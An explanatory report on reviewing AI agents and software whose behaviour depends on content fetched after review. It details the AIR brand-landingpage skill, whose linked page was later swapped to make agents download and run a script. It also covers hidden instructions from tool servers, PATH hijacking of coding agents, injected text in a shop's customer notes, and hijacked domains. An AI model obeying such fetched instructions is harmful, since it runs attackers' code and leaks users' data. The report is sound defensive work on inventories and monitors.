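# Reviewing software and AI systems whose behaviour depends on content fetched at run time

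## How a reviewed system can change without being edited

Most organisations review software before they rely on it. A reviewer reads the code, runs tests or does both, then approves or rejects a particular version. The approval is useful only while the software behaves as it did when it was reviewed. This is fairly safe to assume for a program that carries everything it needs in its own files, since the same files given the same input will usually do the same thing. But many programs fetch settings from a server, load documents as they run, or call other companies' services. AI systems do all of this and may also follow instructions in the text they fetch. The behaviour of such systems can change a great deal after the review without any change to their files.

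### What the reviewer holds

The *artifact* is whatever the reviewer receives: code, a prompt (the standing written instructions for a language model), a model, or a package of such things. *External state* is anything outside the artifact that the artifact reads after review and that can change what it does, such as a setting on a server, a web page or a database record. *Review time* is the moment when the reviewer examines the artifact, and *run time* covers the later moments when it operates. With these terms the basic picture fits on one line:

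behaviour = f(artifact, external state, user's input)

The reviewer receives only the artifact, but can try many user inputs and look up the external state on the day of the review. Let A be the artifact, E₀ the external state at review time, Eₜ the external state at a later time t, and u a user's input. Testing at review time gives information about f(A, E₀, u), but users later get f(A, Eₜ, u). An operator can confirm that A is unchanged by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents, but a matching hash for A doesn't show whether Eₜ still equals E₀. Language models can also give different answers to the same inputs on different runs, but changes in the external state would be a problem even with a perfectly repeatable model.

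The boundary between the artifact and external state depends on what the reviewer received. A language model is part of the artifact if the package includes its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. If the program instead calls the same model through a provider's network service, the model is external state, because the provider can replace it.

Programmers call the underlying design choice *late binding*, which means leaving part of a program's meaning open until it runs. Early binding settles that part beforehand. In programming languages, the term usually concerns which piece of code a name refers to, but the idea also applies to settings, documents and models. A shop that writes a refund limit of $100 into its code has bound the limit early, and changing it takes a new version of the program. If the code instead fetches the limit from a server, the shop has bound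 it late, and an employee can change it in a minute. Programmers call settings fetched this way *remote configuration*. They let an engineer switch off a faulty feature without waiting for a release, and they give a customer who asks about opening hours today's hours. The drawbacks fall mostly on the reviewer, who can't tell from the code alone what the settings will be.

How much fetched content can change a reviewed program's behaviour depends on how the program uses it. If the code only compares a fetched number with a refund amount, changing the number can move one threshold, and a careful reader of the code can see which one. A script that the program downloads and runs can do whatever the program's permissions allow. The effect of text given to a language model is harder to place between these extremes, and such text causes much of the difficulty in reviewing AI systems.

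### Agents, skills and prompt injection

An *agent* is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a file reader, a browser or a payment service. The software around the model gives it a text, and the model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and passes the full text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final reply. *The Next AI Supply Chain Risk* (Janus and Simpson, 2026) describes ordinary users who already run agents on their own machines to browse the web, manage files and write code.

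A *tool definition* is text that describes to the model what a tool does and how to call it, and *tool output* is what the tool returns. When an outside company runs the tool, both can arrive from that company's server at run time. The definition can steer the agent as well as document the tool. *From Static Skill Scans to Runtime Agent Control*, a blog post by Ory, which sells access control for agents, describes malicious tool servers whose hidden instructions are meant to make an agent open sensitive files or send out private data.

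An *agent skill* is a folder of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads to do a kind of task. According to Palo Alto Networks' *AI Skill Security (Preview)*, a skill must include an instruction file named SKILL.md and may include scripts, prompts and configuration files. People share skills through public registries, much as programmers share code libraries. Agents give a skill roughly the same authority as a user's own prompt, according to The Hacker News. This is by design, because a skill would be useless if the agent ignored it.

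*Prompt injection* is text in fetched content that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or its operator, the organisation that deploys it. It is possible because instructions and fetched material both reach the model as text. The software can mark who each passage came from, and developers train models to respect these marks, but the models only tend to do so, and the surrounding software does not enforce it. In the refund program above, by contrast, whatever number the server sent, the code would use it only as a limit.

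### Four ways to examine a system

In *code review*, a person other than the author reads the source code, usually before a change goes into the shared version. The reader can ask what a passage is for and notice when a link leads somewhere odd. When a program fetches content at run time, the code shows where the content comes from and what the program then does with it, but not the content itself.

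*Static analysis* is the automatic examination of a program, without running it, to establish facts about how it could behave. At its strongest, it covers every possible run, for instance by proving that the code never issues a refund without first checking the limit. The scanners that registries use on skills do something similar but less rigorous. Palo Alto Networks' scanner analyses an uploaded skill package, compares the findings with the customer's policy and returns "Allowed" or "Blocked". A scanner of this type can at least report that an outside dependency exists. For example, the security company Snyk audited a skill that runs a package fetched over the network (*moai-platform-stitch*, 2026) and issued a medium-level warning under a rule for run-time addresses that control an agent. Readers can use such a warning to find the dependency, but not to learn what the address will return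 next month.

Nobody can yet predict in general what a large model will do by reading its weights, so testers use *model evaluation*, which means running the model on chosen inputs and scoring the results. For a refund agent, they might write several hundred customer messages, supply the help pages and order records that go with them, and count how often the agent grants a refund it should have refused. The score describes how that model handles those messages with that supporting content. It is usually harder to determine how far the score carries over to other content.

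The fourth approach, *run-time monitoring*, begins after the other three have finished. It watches the system in use, and an *execution monitor* can also stop an action before it takes effect. Ory frames the decision as whether this agent, acting for this user, may take this action at this moment. By then the external state has arrived and had any influence it will have on that action, so nobody has to predict it. But because the system is already in use, a mistaken refusal inconveniences a real customer, and no monitor can recall an e-mail that has already been sent.

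### The brand-landingpage skill

In the spring of 2026, the security firm AIR built a skill called brand-landingpage to show that the signs people rely on to trust a skill would not stop a bad one. Its report, *The Story of Skills* by Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo, appeared on 22 June. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, later examined the traces the experiment left on the code-hosting site GitHub and separated what AIR reports about itself from what an outsider can check.

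The skill was for making a landing page, a web page that introduces a product. The agent would interview the user about the brand, generate a design with Google's design tool Stitch, and revise it until the user was satisfied. Skillstore's *brand-landingpage*, a registry entry with a security audit, lists four files and 841 lines, mostly about things like interview questions, colours and fonts. A short setup part near the start of the instruction file gave directions for installing Stitch's software kit with the help of online documentation. The link to that documentation was in a separate section towards the end of the file. Hoppe found no malicious line in the instruction file and thought the setup advice was what an honest author would write for a young product. Only the link's address was wrong, because Google hosts Stitch on its own domain and the link led to a domain that contained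 the product's name but belonged to AIR.

At first the link led to the genuine Stitch documentation. One scanner verdict from this early period survives on skills.sh, a registry that combines audits from three services. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), dated 23 April, gives the skill a pass and a risk level of "SAFE". The report covers the link, attributing its domain to the tool's vendor and calling the installation "a standard setup procedure for the core functionality".

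The attribution was already false on 23 April, and anyone who looked up where Google hosts Stitch could have corrected it. The favourable view of the documentation was more defensible because, according to AIR, an agent that followthe link in those early days would have found Google's own instructions. Checking who owned the domain would have caught this skill, but it would not have helped if a page's rightful owner later rewrote it or if the domain changed hands.

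Links in a skill can also start leading to harmful pages without the skill's author intending it. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the company Manifold Security found scam redirects on placeholder domains, which are addresses that writers use as stand-ins. The domains appeared in 349 skills and 359,000 files on GitHub. Manifold observed the redirects on macOS, and they were cloaked, meaning that the server showed them only to some visitors. A reviewer who opens such a link may therefore get a harmless page while a user gets the scam.

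To find users, AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, which work like bookmarks but which many people take as a recommendation. The skill was accepted after a few days. AIR also ran an Instagram advertisement for marketers, salespeople and designers. A second audit, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), dated 2 May, covers the copy in that repository. It again rates the skill "SAFE" and notes that the agent may install the software kit, but doesn't mention the link.

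Once the skill had spread, AIR replaced the page behind its link with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's e-mail address to AIR, which used the addresses to count the agents it had reached. AIR did this without editing the skill, so a hash of the skill's files would have been the same before and after the swap. A hostile script could have read files or moved data, within the limits of the agent's access.

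AIR estimates that roughly 26,000 agents were involved, some of them on corporate accounts, but nobody else has confirmed the figure. AIR also has a commercial interest in the finding. It was launching a managed skill marketplace when it published the report, and it has a firewall product that evaluates skills, plugins and tool servers (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). On skills.sh, the listing for the popular copy (*brand-landingpage*, 2026) shows about 27,500 installs, and the listing for the first copy (*brand-landingpage*, 2026) shows 64. Those counts make AIR's figure plausible, but an install does not show that an agent later opened the link and ran the script. The Next Web, in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, has the same reservations about the scale but accepts the method, because the scanners do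 examine only the submitted package.

AIR says that every scanner *it tested* marked the skill as safe, but another registry, ClawHub, flagged a similar skill called Brand Frontend. That skill's text, which Implexa's *Brand Landing Page Designer* reproduces, is nearly the same as AIR's but links to a different domain. ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026) gives the skill a verdict of "suspicious" on 19 April, with medium confidence, partly because the agent might install software from a source that the registry entry did not specify. Another set of checks in the same report includes a medium-level finding about installing software before the user has agreed, although all 64 antivirus products found nothing. A scanner could therefore flag this design in advance, because the findings concerned how much freedom the skill gave the agent and did not depend on knowing what the linked page would later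 contain.

The skill's file was still online when Hoppe wrote in late September. Tessl's *brand-landingpage*, the skill's entry in another registry, shows a pass from Snyk with no findings. It is not obvious what Snyk should have found from the file alone. Ory reports AIR's conclusion that a skill's effective content includes the web resources it refers to as well as the files in its folder. Unless someone pins such a page, so that the agent accepts only one exact version, a review of the skill covers the page only as it was that day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a similar warning in its documentation about skills that fetch external URLs. The Hacker News adds that real attackers had been using the technique for months.

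### A shop's support agent

The same structure turns up in business systems whose authors mean no harm. Take an invented case, an online shop with a support agent that answers customers, issues refunds and sends e-mail. The shop gives a reviewer the program's code, the prompt and the list of tools. The reviewer approves them, and from then on these files never change. At run time the agent also reads the following:

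- a remote setting, `max_refund`, which is the largest refund the agent may issue without a member of staff, and which the refund code compares with every amount;
- the shop's help pages, which 30 members of staff can edit and which contain the rules on returns and delivery;
- order records, including a free-text field in which customers write such things as a note to the courier;
- the definition of the e-mail tool, which another company serves from its own computers.

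The language model is external state too. A provider hosts it, and the shop reaches it over the network.

Suppose a customer writes on Monday that a $180 coffee machine arrived broken. The `max_refund` setting is $100, so the code refuses the refund and the agent passes the case to staff. On Tuesday an employee raises `max_refund` to $200 to shorten the queue, and another customer with the same complaint gets a refund within a minute. On Wednesday someone rewrites the help page on damaged goods, and the agent starts asking for a photograph first. By the end of the week the provider has updated the model, and the agent now waives the photograph more often when a customer sounds upset. The shop has handled the same complaint in four different ways, although the approved files would have passed a hash comparison every day that week.

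All of those changes came from people doing their jobs. But anyone who buys something can also write to the order records, and could use the field meant for the courier to address the agent. The company behind the e-mail tool could reword the tool's definition for legitimate reasons, or an intruder on its server could do so maliciously. Either way, the new text would reach a model that can issue refunds. The agent handles 50,000 conversations a month, or about 70 an hour, so a bad edit to a help page could affect nearly 280 of them if it took four hours to correct.

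## Listing everything the system reads after review

A reviewer can't judge an input without knowing it exists, so the reviewer starts with an inventory of all the external state the system reads, with one row for each item. The reviewer builds the inventory by reading the artifact, then corrects it with a trial run, because each method finds items the other misses.

### Four facts about each item

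The reviewer reads the code, the prompt, the configuration files and any documentation in the package, and lists every web address, install command, database query and outside service, every file the program opens outside its own folder, and every environment variable (a named setting that the operating system passes to a program). The reviewer then checks what each of these fetches. If a script on the list downloads another script, that one gets its own row. The search stops when an item fetches nothing further or when the reviewer can't see inside it, as with another company's server. Such a server stays on the list, marked as unknown.

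Each row then records who can change the item, when the system reads it again, whether a change leaves a trace, and how much the item can affect the system's behaviour.

"Who can change it" should name people or groups, including those who could gain the ability later. For example, whoever controls a web page's domain can change the page, and control of the domain may pass to someone else.

How soon a program next reads an item determines how fast a change to it spreads. Some programs read an item once, at installation, and others read it at every request. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues describe a skill for the website Moltbook that runs unsupervised every few hours. Each time, it directs the agent to check the site for a newer version of the skill's instructions and download it. The site's operator could therefore change what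 every user's agent does within hours.

A trace helps only if the system's operator can see it. GitHub keeps a history of each public file, but most web pages show visitors only the latest text. If an item has no visible history, the operator can save a copy each time the system reads it.

Power over behaviour has four levels. Plain data is only stored or displayed by the program, such as a product photograph. A parameter, such as the shop's `max_refund`, selects among behaviours that the code already contains. An instruction is any text that reaches a model, whether or not its author meant it as an instruction. Executable code is anything the computer will run. The level depends on how the system uses the item, so the same note to a courier is plain data for a label printer and an instruction for a support agent. If the reviewer is unsure which level applies, they should enter the higher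 one.

### What a reader overlooks

Install commands are easy to underrate because they are short. One skill for trading digital currency lets the agent run `npx awal@latest trade`. The `npx` command downloads a JavaScript package if necessary and runs it, and `latest` selects the newest version available at that moment. The package may depend on others, each with its own maintainers. One line in the skill can therefore run code from several packages, and that code may change within a week.

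An approval can also cover less than the user thinks. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks its user to approve each hook (a command that runs at a fixed point in a session) and stores a hash of the hook's definition. As Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) explains, the hash does not cover the contents of a script that the hook starts, so someone could rewrite the script without invalidating the approval.

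The same post describes files that take effect once a user tells a coding agent to trust a project folder. Codex starts any local tool server that the project's configuration defines, even if nobody calls the tool. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a project can change `PATH`, the environment variable that lists the folders where the operating system looks for programs. Claude Code runs the version-control program Git at startup, so a project can put its own folder first in the list and have Claude Code run a fake `git`. Both methods worked before the user typed a prompt. `PATH` looks like a parameter in an inventory, but here it determined which code ran.

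Skills can arrive with a project too. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) lists the four usual places from which Claude Code loads skills, according to Anthropic's documentation: the organisation's settings, the user's own folder, the project and installed plugins. Claude Code also loads them from nested folders when the user works there, and from folders that the user adds for extra context. Some skills contain commands that run before the model sees any of the text. When Datadog tested one with Claude Opus 4.6, the model said it would not execute the skill, but the command had already run. Such commands belong in the inventory as executable code, even though they sit in a file of written instructions.

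Links in documentation are a different problem because an agent may open one in the middle of a task and do what the page says, whereas a human programmer treats it as something to consult if necessary. AIR's landing-page skill relied on this, and Anthropic's warning about skills that fetch external URLs applies to such links too. The reviewer should therefore list the links in every text the agent might read, including reference files and examples. *Structured Security Auditing and Robustness Enhancement for Untrusted Agent Skills* (2026) found that the main instruction file alone did not provide enough information for an audit. When one of its auditing methods received the whole package instead, the share of exactly correct overall verdicts rose from 62% to 80%.

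Some addresses appear nowhere in the artifact because the model makes them up. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, asked models about many brands and received links to domains that did not exist. SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) reports that different models often invented the same domains, which makes it easier for an attacker to guess which to register. In two cases attackers had already registered such a domain, one resembling a national postal service's and the other a bank's. If an agent can open any address, the inventory needs a row for "any page on the web".

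### Tracing a trial run

For the trial run, the reviewer installs the system on a disposable machine without real credentials and gives it a set of ordinary tasks. Monitoring software records every program started, every file opened and every network connection. Recording has to begin before the system starts, because project files can take effect before the first prompt. Afterwards the reviewer compares the record with the inventory and adds any missing items to the inventory. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) calls this kind of analysis, in which a skill runs in isolation under observation, the most reliable way to detect harmful skills.

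A trace would expose the false `git` because it shows the full path of the program that ran, which is inside the project. Datadog suggests looking for coding agents that start Git, Python or a command shell from inside the project folder, especially before the first prompt. Legitimate activity can look similar, so Datadog also recommends checking which program started which, and when.

In the shop's case, the trace would show that the e-mail company's server sends the model the tool definition at the start of a conversation and a delivery report after each message. A reviewer who had read only the list of tools could easily have missed the delivery reports.

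The trace also has gaps. If the agent follows a certain link in one conversation out of 50, then 20 trial conversations will miss it about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). The reviewer would need about 150 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A backup server that the program contacts only when the main one fails will appear in the code but probably not in the trace. The trace doesn't reach beyond the network connection, so the reviewer can see that the e-mail company's server replied but not where the company got the text. Finally, a cloaked page may look harmless from the test machine.

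### How common run-time fetching is

Snyk's warning W012 covers addresses whose content, fetched at run time, controls an agent. Snyk's *aiconfig-tools* (2026) applies it to a skill that fetches tool definitions at run time from LaunchDarkly, a remote configuration service. These definitions determine how the model calls functions, so anyone with permission to edit them can change the agent's behaviour without touching the skill. Nothing here suggests malice, since such services are meant for changing settings remotely, and Snyk rates the finding as medium. Snyk's *code-review* (2026) gives the same warning for a skill that tells the agent to fetch the current version of a rules document from GitHub and review code by it.

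In February 2026, Snyk scanned 3,984 skills. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report dependencies of this kind in 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub and in 2 of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. The wider category of skills that fetch outside content for the model to process makes up 17.7% of the ClawHub skills and 9% of the skills.sh group. Many of these skills are harmless by design, but an attacker can plant instructions in the content they fetch even if the skill's author did nothing wrong (Snyk, 2026).

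Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar rate by another method in *Semia*. They audited 13,728 skills, mostly from marketplaces for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent whose skill registry is ClawHub. Their tool, also called Semia, uses a language model to translate each skill into simple facts, for example that an action signs a payment or that a person must approve it. Automatic checks reject a translation that contains broken references or omits too much of the original. Fixed logical rules then search the facts for dangerous paths, such as one from an incoming message to a payment without approval.

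More than half of the skills had at least one critical risk, but few of these risks seem to concern content fetched at run time. Two of the authors labelled 541 sampled skills by hand and found 301 risky. Of these, 278 could take a powerful action, such as running a command, without a person's approval. Only 14 fell into the category closest to this report's subject, "unverifiable dependency source", which covers remote scripts, unpinned packages and endpoints that an auditor can't identify. That is 2.6% of the sample, close to Snyk's 2.9%.

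Both figures probably underestimate how many skills need an inventory. Semia's rule for this category applies only when the tool can't determine where a call goes, so an explicit link to a page that may change next month doesn't trigger it. The AIR skill showed that Snyk's scanner can also pass a skill that links to such a page. Semia also missed 15 of the risks the authors had labelled, in each case because the text it analysed didn't include details of an outside interface.

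Research by Palo Alto Networks suggests that copying the inventory from a skill's own description would be a mistake. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* presents a method called behavioural integrity verification, which Wu, Li and Liu (2026) set out in full in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*. The method sorts what skills do into 29 capabilities, such as reading credentials or sending data over a network. It compares the capabilities that a skill's metadata declares with those that code analysis and a language model find in its code and instructions, to identify capabilities that are undeclared or are declared but unused.

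The researchers applied the method to 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry and found a mismatch in either direction in 80.0% of them, or 91.0% under a broader count. They attributed 81.1% of the mismatches to developers' oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. These numbers measure poor documentation more than run-time fetching, since a skill that declares network access can still download anything. But the researchers also found 1,199 mismatches that fit the pattern of downloading something and then executing it.

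### Addresses that change hands

An entry in the inventory can also become wrong after the review, even if nobody is targeting the system, for example when it points to a placeholder domain. The body that oversees internet names reserves a few domains, such as `example.com`, for documentation, but many authors choose plausible names that anyone can register. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Placeholder third-party[.]com Referenced Across 1,700+ Repositories Now Serves Malicious Content* (2026) reported that one such domain had been showing Windows users a false security check since at least June. The check put a command on their clipboard, with instructions to run it. Mac users saw only a message that the site required Windows.

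Two days later, Ahmed reported scams behind the placeholder domains in 349 skills. These scams appeared on Macs, so a reviewer with only one type of computer could have missed one of the two cases. In both cases, the scammers didn't need to know which systems contained the addresses.

The Hacker News' *An Abandoned CDN Domain Was Re-Registered. Thousands of Sites Still Call It* (2026), also from September, describes the expired domain of a content delivery network, a service that hosts scripts and images for other websites. The network had closed years earlier, and in July 2025 a stranger registered the domain. The new owner now controlled every address under it, and thousands of websites, code repositories and documentation pages still referred to those addresses. When the article was published, the domain's main page offered a media downloader surrounded by advertisements. The affected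 sites' operators had noticed nothing, because nothing had broken. The article, which promotes a monitoring service called Report URI, compares the case with polyfill.io, a domain that supplied a script to more than 110,000 sites. It changed owners in 2024 and began redirecting some mobile visitors.

Buyers who specialise in expired domains re-registered about 65,000 of them a day in the first half of 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Spend Nearly $7 Million on Expired Domains to Redirect Traffic* (2026). Attackers exploit some of these domains for the traffic and reputation built up under previous owners, so it is worth recording each domain's current owner and registration expiry date in the inventory.

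### The support agent's inventory

The shop's inventory has five rows. The language model doesn't fit neatly into any of the four levels of power. The reviewer enters it as executable code because a new version could change every reply and every request to use a tool.

| Item | Who can change it | When the agent reads it again | Does a change leave a trace? | Power over behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
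| `max_refund` setting | Employees with access to the settings server | At every refund | Yes, the server logs the author and time | Parameter |
| Help pages | 30 members of staff | Whenever a question calls for them | Yes, each page has an edit history | Instruction to the model |
| Order records, including the note to the courier | Any customer, and the shop's staff | In every conversation about an order | No, the database keeps only the current text | Instruction to the model |
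| E-mail tool's definition and delivery reports | The company that runs the tool, or an intruder on its server | At the start of each conversation and after each e-mail | Not unless the shop saves copies | Instruction to the model |
| Language model | The provider | At every step of every conversation | Only if the provider announces it | Executable code, in effect |

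## Choosing claims that a review can support

After finishing the inventory, the reviewer knows what may change after the review and must still decide what to claim about the system. "The agent is safe" is too vague to check, and "the agent passed its tests" covers only the test conditions. A claim that people can rely on later specifies a rule for the system's behaviour and the external states in which that rule holds.

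### Universal, conditional and rate claims

As before, A is the artifact, E the external state, u a user's input and f(A, E, u) the resulting behaviour. Let P be a rule that any given behaviour either keeps or breaks. A *universal* claim covers every external state:

for all E and all u: f(A, E, u) keeps P

For the shop's support agent, the reviewer might claim that the program never issues a refund above the `max_refund` value it has just fetched, unless a member of staff approves it. The reviewer can establish this from the refund code alone, because the code makes the comparison whatever number the server returns and whatever the model requests. The claim is quite modest, since the agent may refund up to $20,000 without breaking the rule if an employee types 20000 instead of 200. The code also checks each refund separately, so the agent could refund a $180 coffee machine in two parts of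 $90 under a limit of $100.

A *conditional* claim covers the states that meet a written condition C:

for all E that meet C, and all u: f(A, E, u) keeps P

An example of a conditional claim is "while `max_refund` is between $0 and $200, no single refund exceeds $200 without staff approval". The shop has no assurance when the setting is outside that range, so something must check the setting each time the program fetches it. A condition must therefore be something that can be checked reliably. Nobody can reliably check that "the help pages contain no misleading instructions", but a program can check that each page matches a version an editor has approved.

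A *rate* claim covers states and inputs like those in a sample:

Pr[f(A, E, u) keeps P] ≥ 1 − ε, for E and u drawn from D

Here D is the population from which the testers drew their sample, and ε is the highest failure rate the claim allows. The shop might claim that in conversations like October's that concern damaged goods, the agent asks for a photograph at least 98% of the time. If 2,000 of October's 50,000 conversations concern damaged goods, the agent could fail to ask in about 40 of them without contradicting the claim. Because the figure comes from a sample, the testers also have to state how confident they are in it.

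A rate claim depends heavily on D, the distribution of cases it covers. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) derives a guarantee of this form for a monitor in which a model, the judge, scores each action that an agent proposes. The operator sets the blocking threshold from examples of past violations, which keeps the expected share of unsafe conversations below a chosen limit. This works only if future violations are as similar to the examples as if both came from the same pool. A customer who writes a note to the courier to fool the judge breaks that assumption. The guarantee can also be useless in practice. With Ray's 35 examples and a limit of 5%, the threshold blocked everything for all 23 judges.

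The rate at which an agent breaks rules can fall a great deal and still not satisfy a cautious operator. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in a customer-service test, and the share of runs that broke a rule fell from 52% to 20%. They argue that if one leaked patient database would be a disaster for a company, the company has to ask which actions its design rules out, however well the agent usually behaves. Universal claims are the most attractive for this purpose because no later change in the external state can make them false. Computer security research has worked out fairly exactly which rules a mechanism can guarantee in this way.

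### What an analysis can decide before the program runs

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), represent a program as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with three tapes. The input tape holds all information that isn't available to the enforcement mechanism beforehand, such as what users type. Content that a program fetches after the review therefore belongs on this tape. The work tape is the program's memory, and the trace tape records the events that the mechanism can observe. A *policy* divides all programs into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

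In this model, static analysis always finishes, and it accepts or rejects a program before the program runs. It can therefore enforce exactly the *decidable* policies, those for which some procedure gives the right answer about every program in finite time. "The program stops within 100 steps" is decidable because a program can read at most 100 symbols of input in 100 steps, and an analyser can try every string of that length. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that "The program eventually stops" is not decidable.

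The same obstacle applies to rules against particular actions. If an analyser could always determine whether a program will ever issue a refund without checking the limit, it could also solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. We could add an unchecked refund after the last line of any calculation that issues no refunds. The new program would issue that refund if and only if the calculation stops, so the analyser could determine whether the calculation stops.

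The shop's refund program may still be easy to analyse. Turing's result rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but people often prove things about individual programs. An automatic tool that has to handle many programs uses a *conservative approximation*, a stricter policy that it can decide. To guarantee that programs eventually stop, for example, it could accept only those that stop within 100 steps and reject a harmless program that needs 101. A tool for refund code might require the comparison with the limit to come directly before every payment, and would reject a correct program that makes the comparison in another file. The developer can trust an acceptance from such a tool, but has to look into each rejection.

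Decidable policies can also be impractical to check. A language model produces a reply of limited length in a bounded number of steps, so a procedure could in principle check a rule about the reply by trying every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) and an input of 1,000 tokens, there would be 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs to try.

### What a monitor gains by waiting

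An execution monitor waits until a program is about to issue an unchecked refund and then intervenes, so it doesn't need to predict whether the program will ever issue one. Hamlen and colleagues use the example of a program that must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk from which a computer starts. No static analysis can decide for every program whether it will obey this policy, but a monitor can enforce the policy by checking each write. A monitor can also enforce the policies that static analysis can, by running the analysis when the program loads. Monitors can therefore enforce strictly more policies than static analysis can.

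This ordering assumes that both mechanisms have the same information. In the model, the monitor receives the program's full text as its first event, but Hamlen and colleagues point out that monitors in real operating systems make little use of it and usually examine each instruction in isolation. If an analyser receives the source code and a monitor receives a compiled version that lacks some of that information, each may be able to enforce policies that the other can't. A monitor on the shop's refund tool might receive only an order number and an amount. It could enforce the limit, but it couldn't tell whether the customer had asked for a refund.

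Even with equal information, static analysis can be preferable to run-time monitoring because it doesn't slow the program down and it finds problems before the program runs. A monitor may detect a violation only partway through work that someone then has to undo.

### Safety properties and a two-state automaton

Waiting also limits the kinds of rule a monitor can enforce. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. It proves that they can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. This follows from three limits on the monitor. It observes only one run, so whether a run breaks the policy must depend on that run alone. It has no information about later steps, so it can't allow a violation that the program might later correct. It also has to act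 after a finite number of steps, so every violation must be detectable within a finite number of steps.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which might stop a downloaded program from leaking a user's data. A monitor can enforce it with an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states. This one has two:

| Current state | Next step is FileRead | Next step is Send | Any other step |
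|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Allow, and change to "file read" | Allow | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Terminate the program | Allow |

The monitor needs only one bit of memory, whatever the program is and whatever the files contain. The operator can therefore make a universal claim about a program that nobody has analysed, provided the monitor recognises every FileRead and every Send. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the definition of Send must include them all.

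This is a serious problem with agents that run arbitrary commands, because a short command can start a script that opens a network connection. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses it by observing what a command does before letting it take effect. The system runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic, then either commits or discards the results. Policies are written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so a policy's writer can prove, for example, that it prevents all network access after the agent reads a sensitive file.

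Tether can also enforce a finer rule than Schneider's automaton. The automaton would be useless to the shop because the support agent reads an order record before almost every e-mail, so it would be terminated at its first reply. Tether labels files as public or sensitive and passes the labels on when data moves. An agent may upload a public report, but if it then copies a sensitive inventory into the report, Tether refuses the same upload command. As a precaution, when a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether gives the second file the first one's label even if no data passed between them. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks cause harm through the meaning of an action and break no rule about data flow, so such a policy can't catch them without blocking useful work.

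### Rules that depend on more than one run

Some policies concern what a program's behaviour depends on, which a reviewer can't determine from a single run. Schneider gives the example of information flowing from one variable to another. Whether the second variable reveals the first depends partly on the values the second would have taken in other runs.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free, but must not let the reasons the user is busy affect what it offers. Suppose it proposes Wednesday at ten, when the user is free, but would have proposed Thursday if one of the user's appointments had been an ordinary meeting instead of a confidential interview. Its choice of day then leaks something about that appointment. Each proposal is acceptable by itself, so only a comparison of the two runs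 exposes the leak.

A monitor that watches single runs and never raises a false alarm therefore can't detect any leak of this type, because each run is acceptable on its own. It could block every proposal made after the assistant has read the reasons, but then it would block many proper ones too. As Schneider noted, monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce a stricter policy than preventing the flow requires.

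A tester can compare runs directly, for example by changing only the note to the courier and checking whether the refund decision changes. But Pandey and colleagues show that when an agent's behaviour is partly random, samples from different situations give only statistical evidence. The tester's claim then has to be about how often the agent makes a given decision.

Program rewriting can enforce some policies that a monitor can't. A rewriter changes a program before it runs so that the result obeys the policy, and it must preserve the behaviour of any program that already obeyed it. Hamlen and colleagues imagine a directory with a secret file, and a policy that every program must behave exactly as it would if the file did not exist. A monitor can't enforce this policy because it would have to establish that a run with the file is equivalent to a run without it. A rewriter can enforce it,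 without finding out which programs react to the file, by replacing the instruction that lists the directory with one that leaves the file out. This prevents programs from reacting to the file and doesn't change the behaviour of those that already ignored it.

The shop could treat the note to the courier the same way. If the program removes that field from every order record before the model receives it, the reviewer can claim that the note never affects a refund. The reviewer would first have to confirm that the model can't get the note another way, such as through a second tool that searches the order database.

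### Violations that a monitor can see but not prevent

A policy that requires something to happen eventually, such as "no user waits forever for a resource", is not a safety property. However long someone has waited, the resource could still arrive, so no finite stretch of a run proves a violation. Setting a maximum wait, as in "no customer waits more than ten minutes for an answer", makes the policy a safety property, because a violation is visible once the time is up. A monitor still can't enforce this limit. It can stop the agent, but time keeps passing and the customer still has no answer. Schneider observed that a limit counted in the program's own steps would be enforceable, since stopping the program also stops the count.

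*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turns this observation into a general test. It distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the ticks of a clock. A rule against logging in for three time units after a failure is enforceable, because the monitor can refuse the login. A rule that a delivery must follow each request within three time units is not enforceable, because the violation occurs when the clock ticks, which the monitor cannot prevent. In general, a rule is enforceable if and only if every violation occurs at an action the monitor can prevent, some procedure can decide whether a run so far is acceptable, and doing nothing counts as acceptable.

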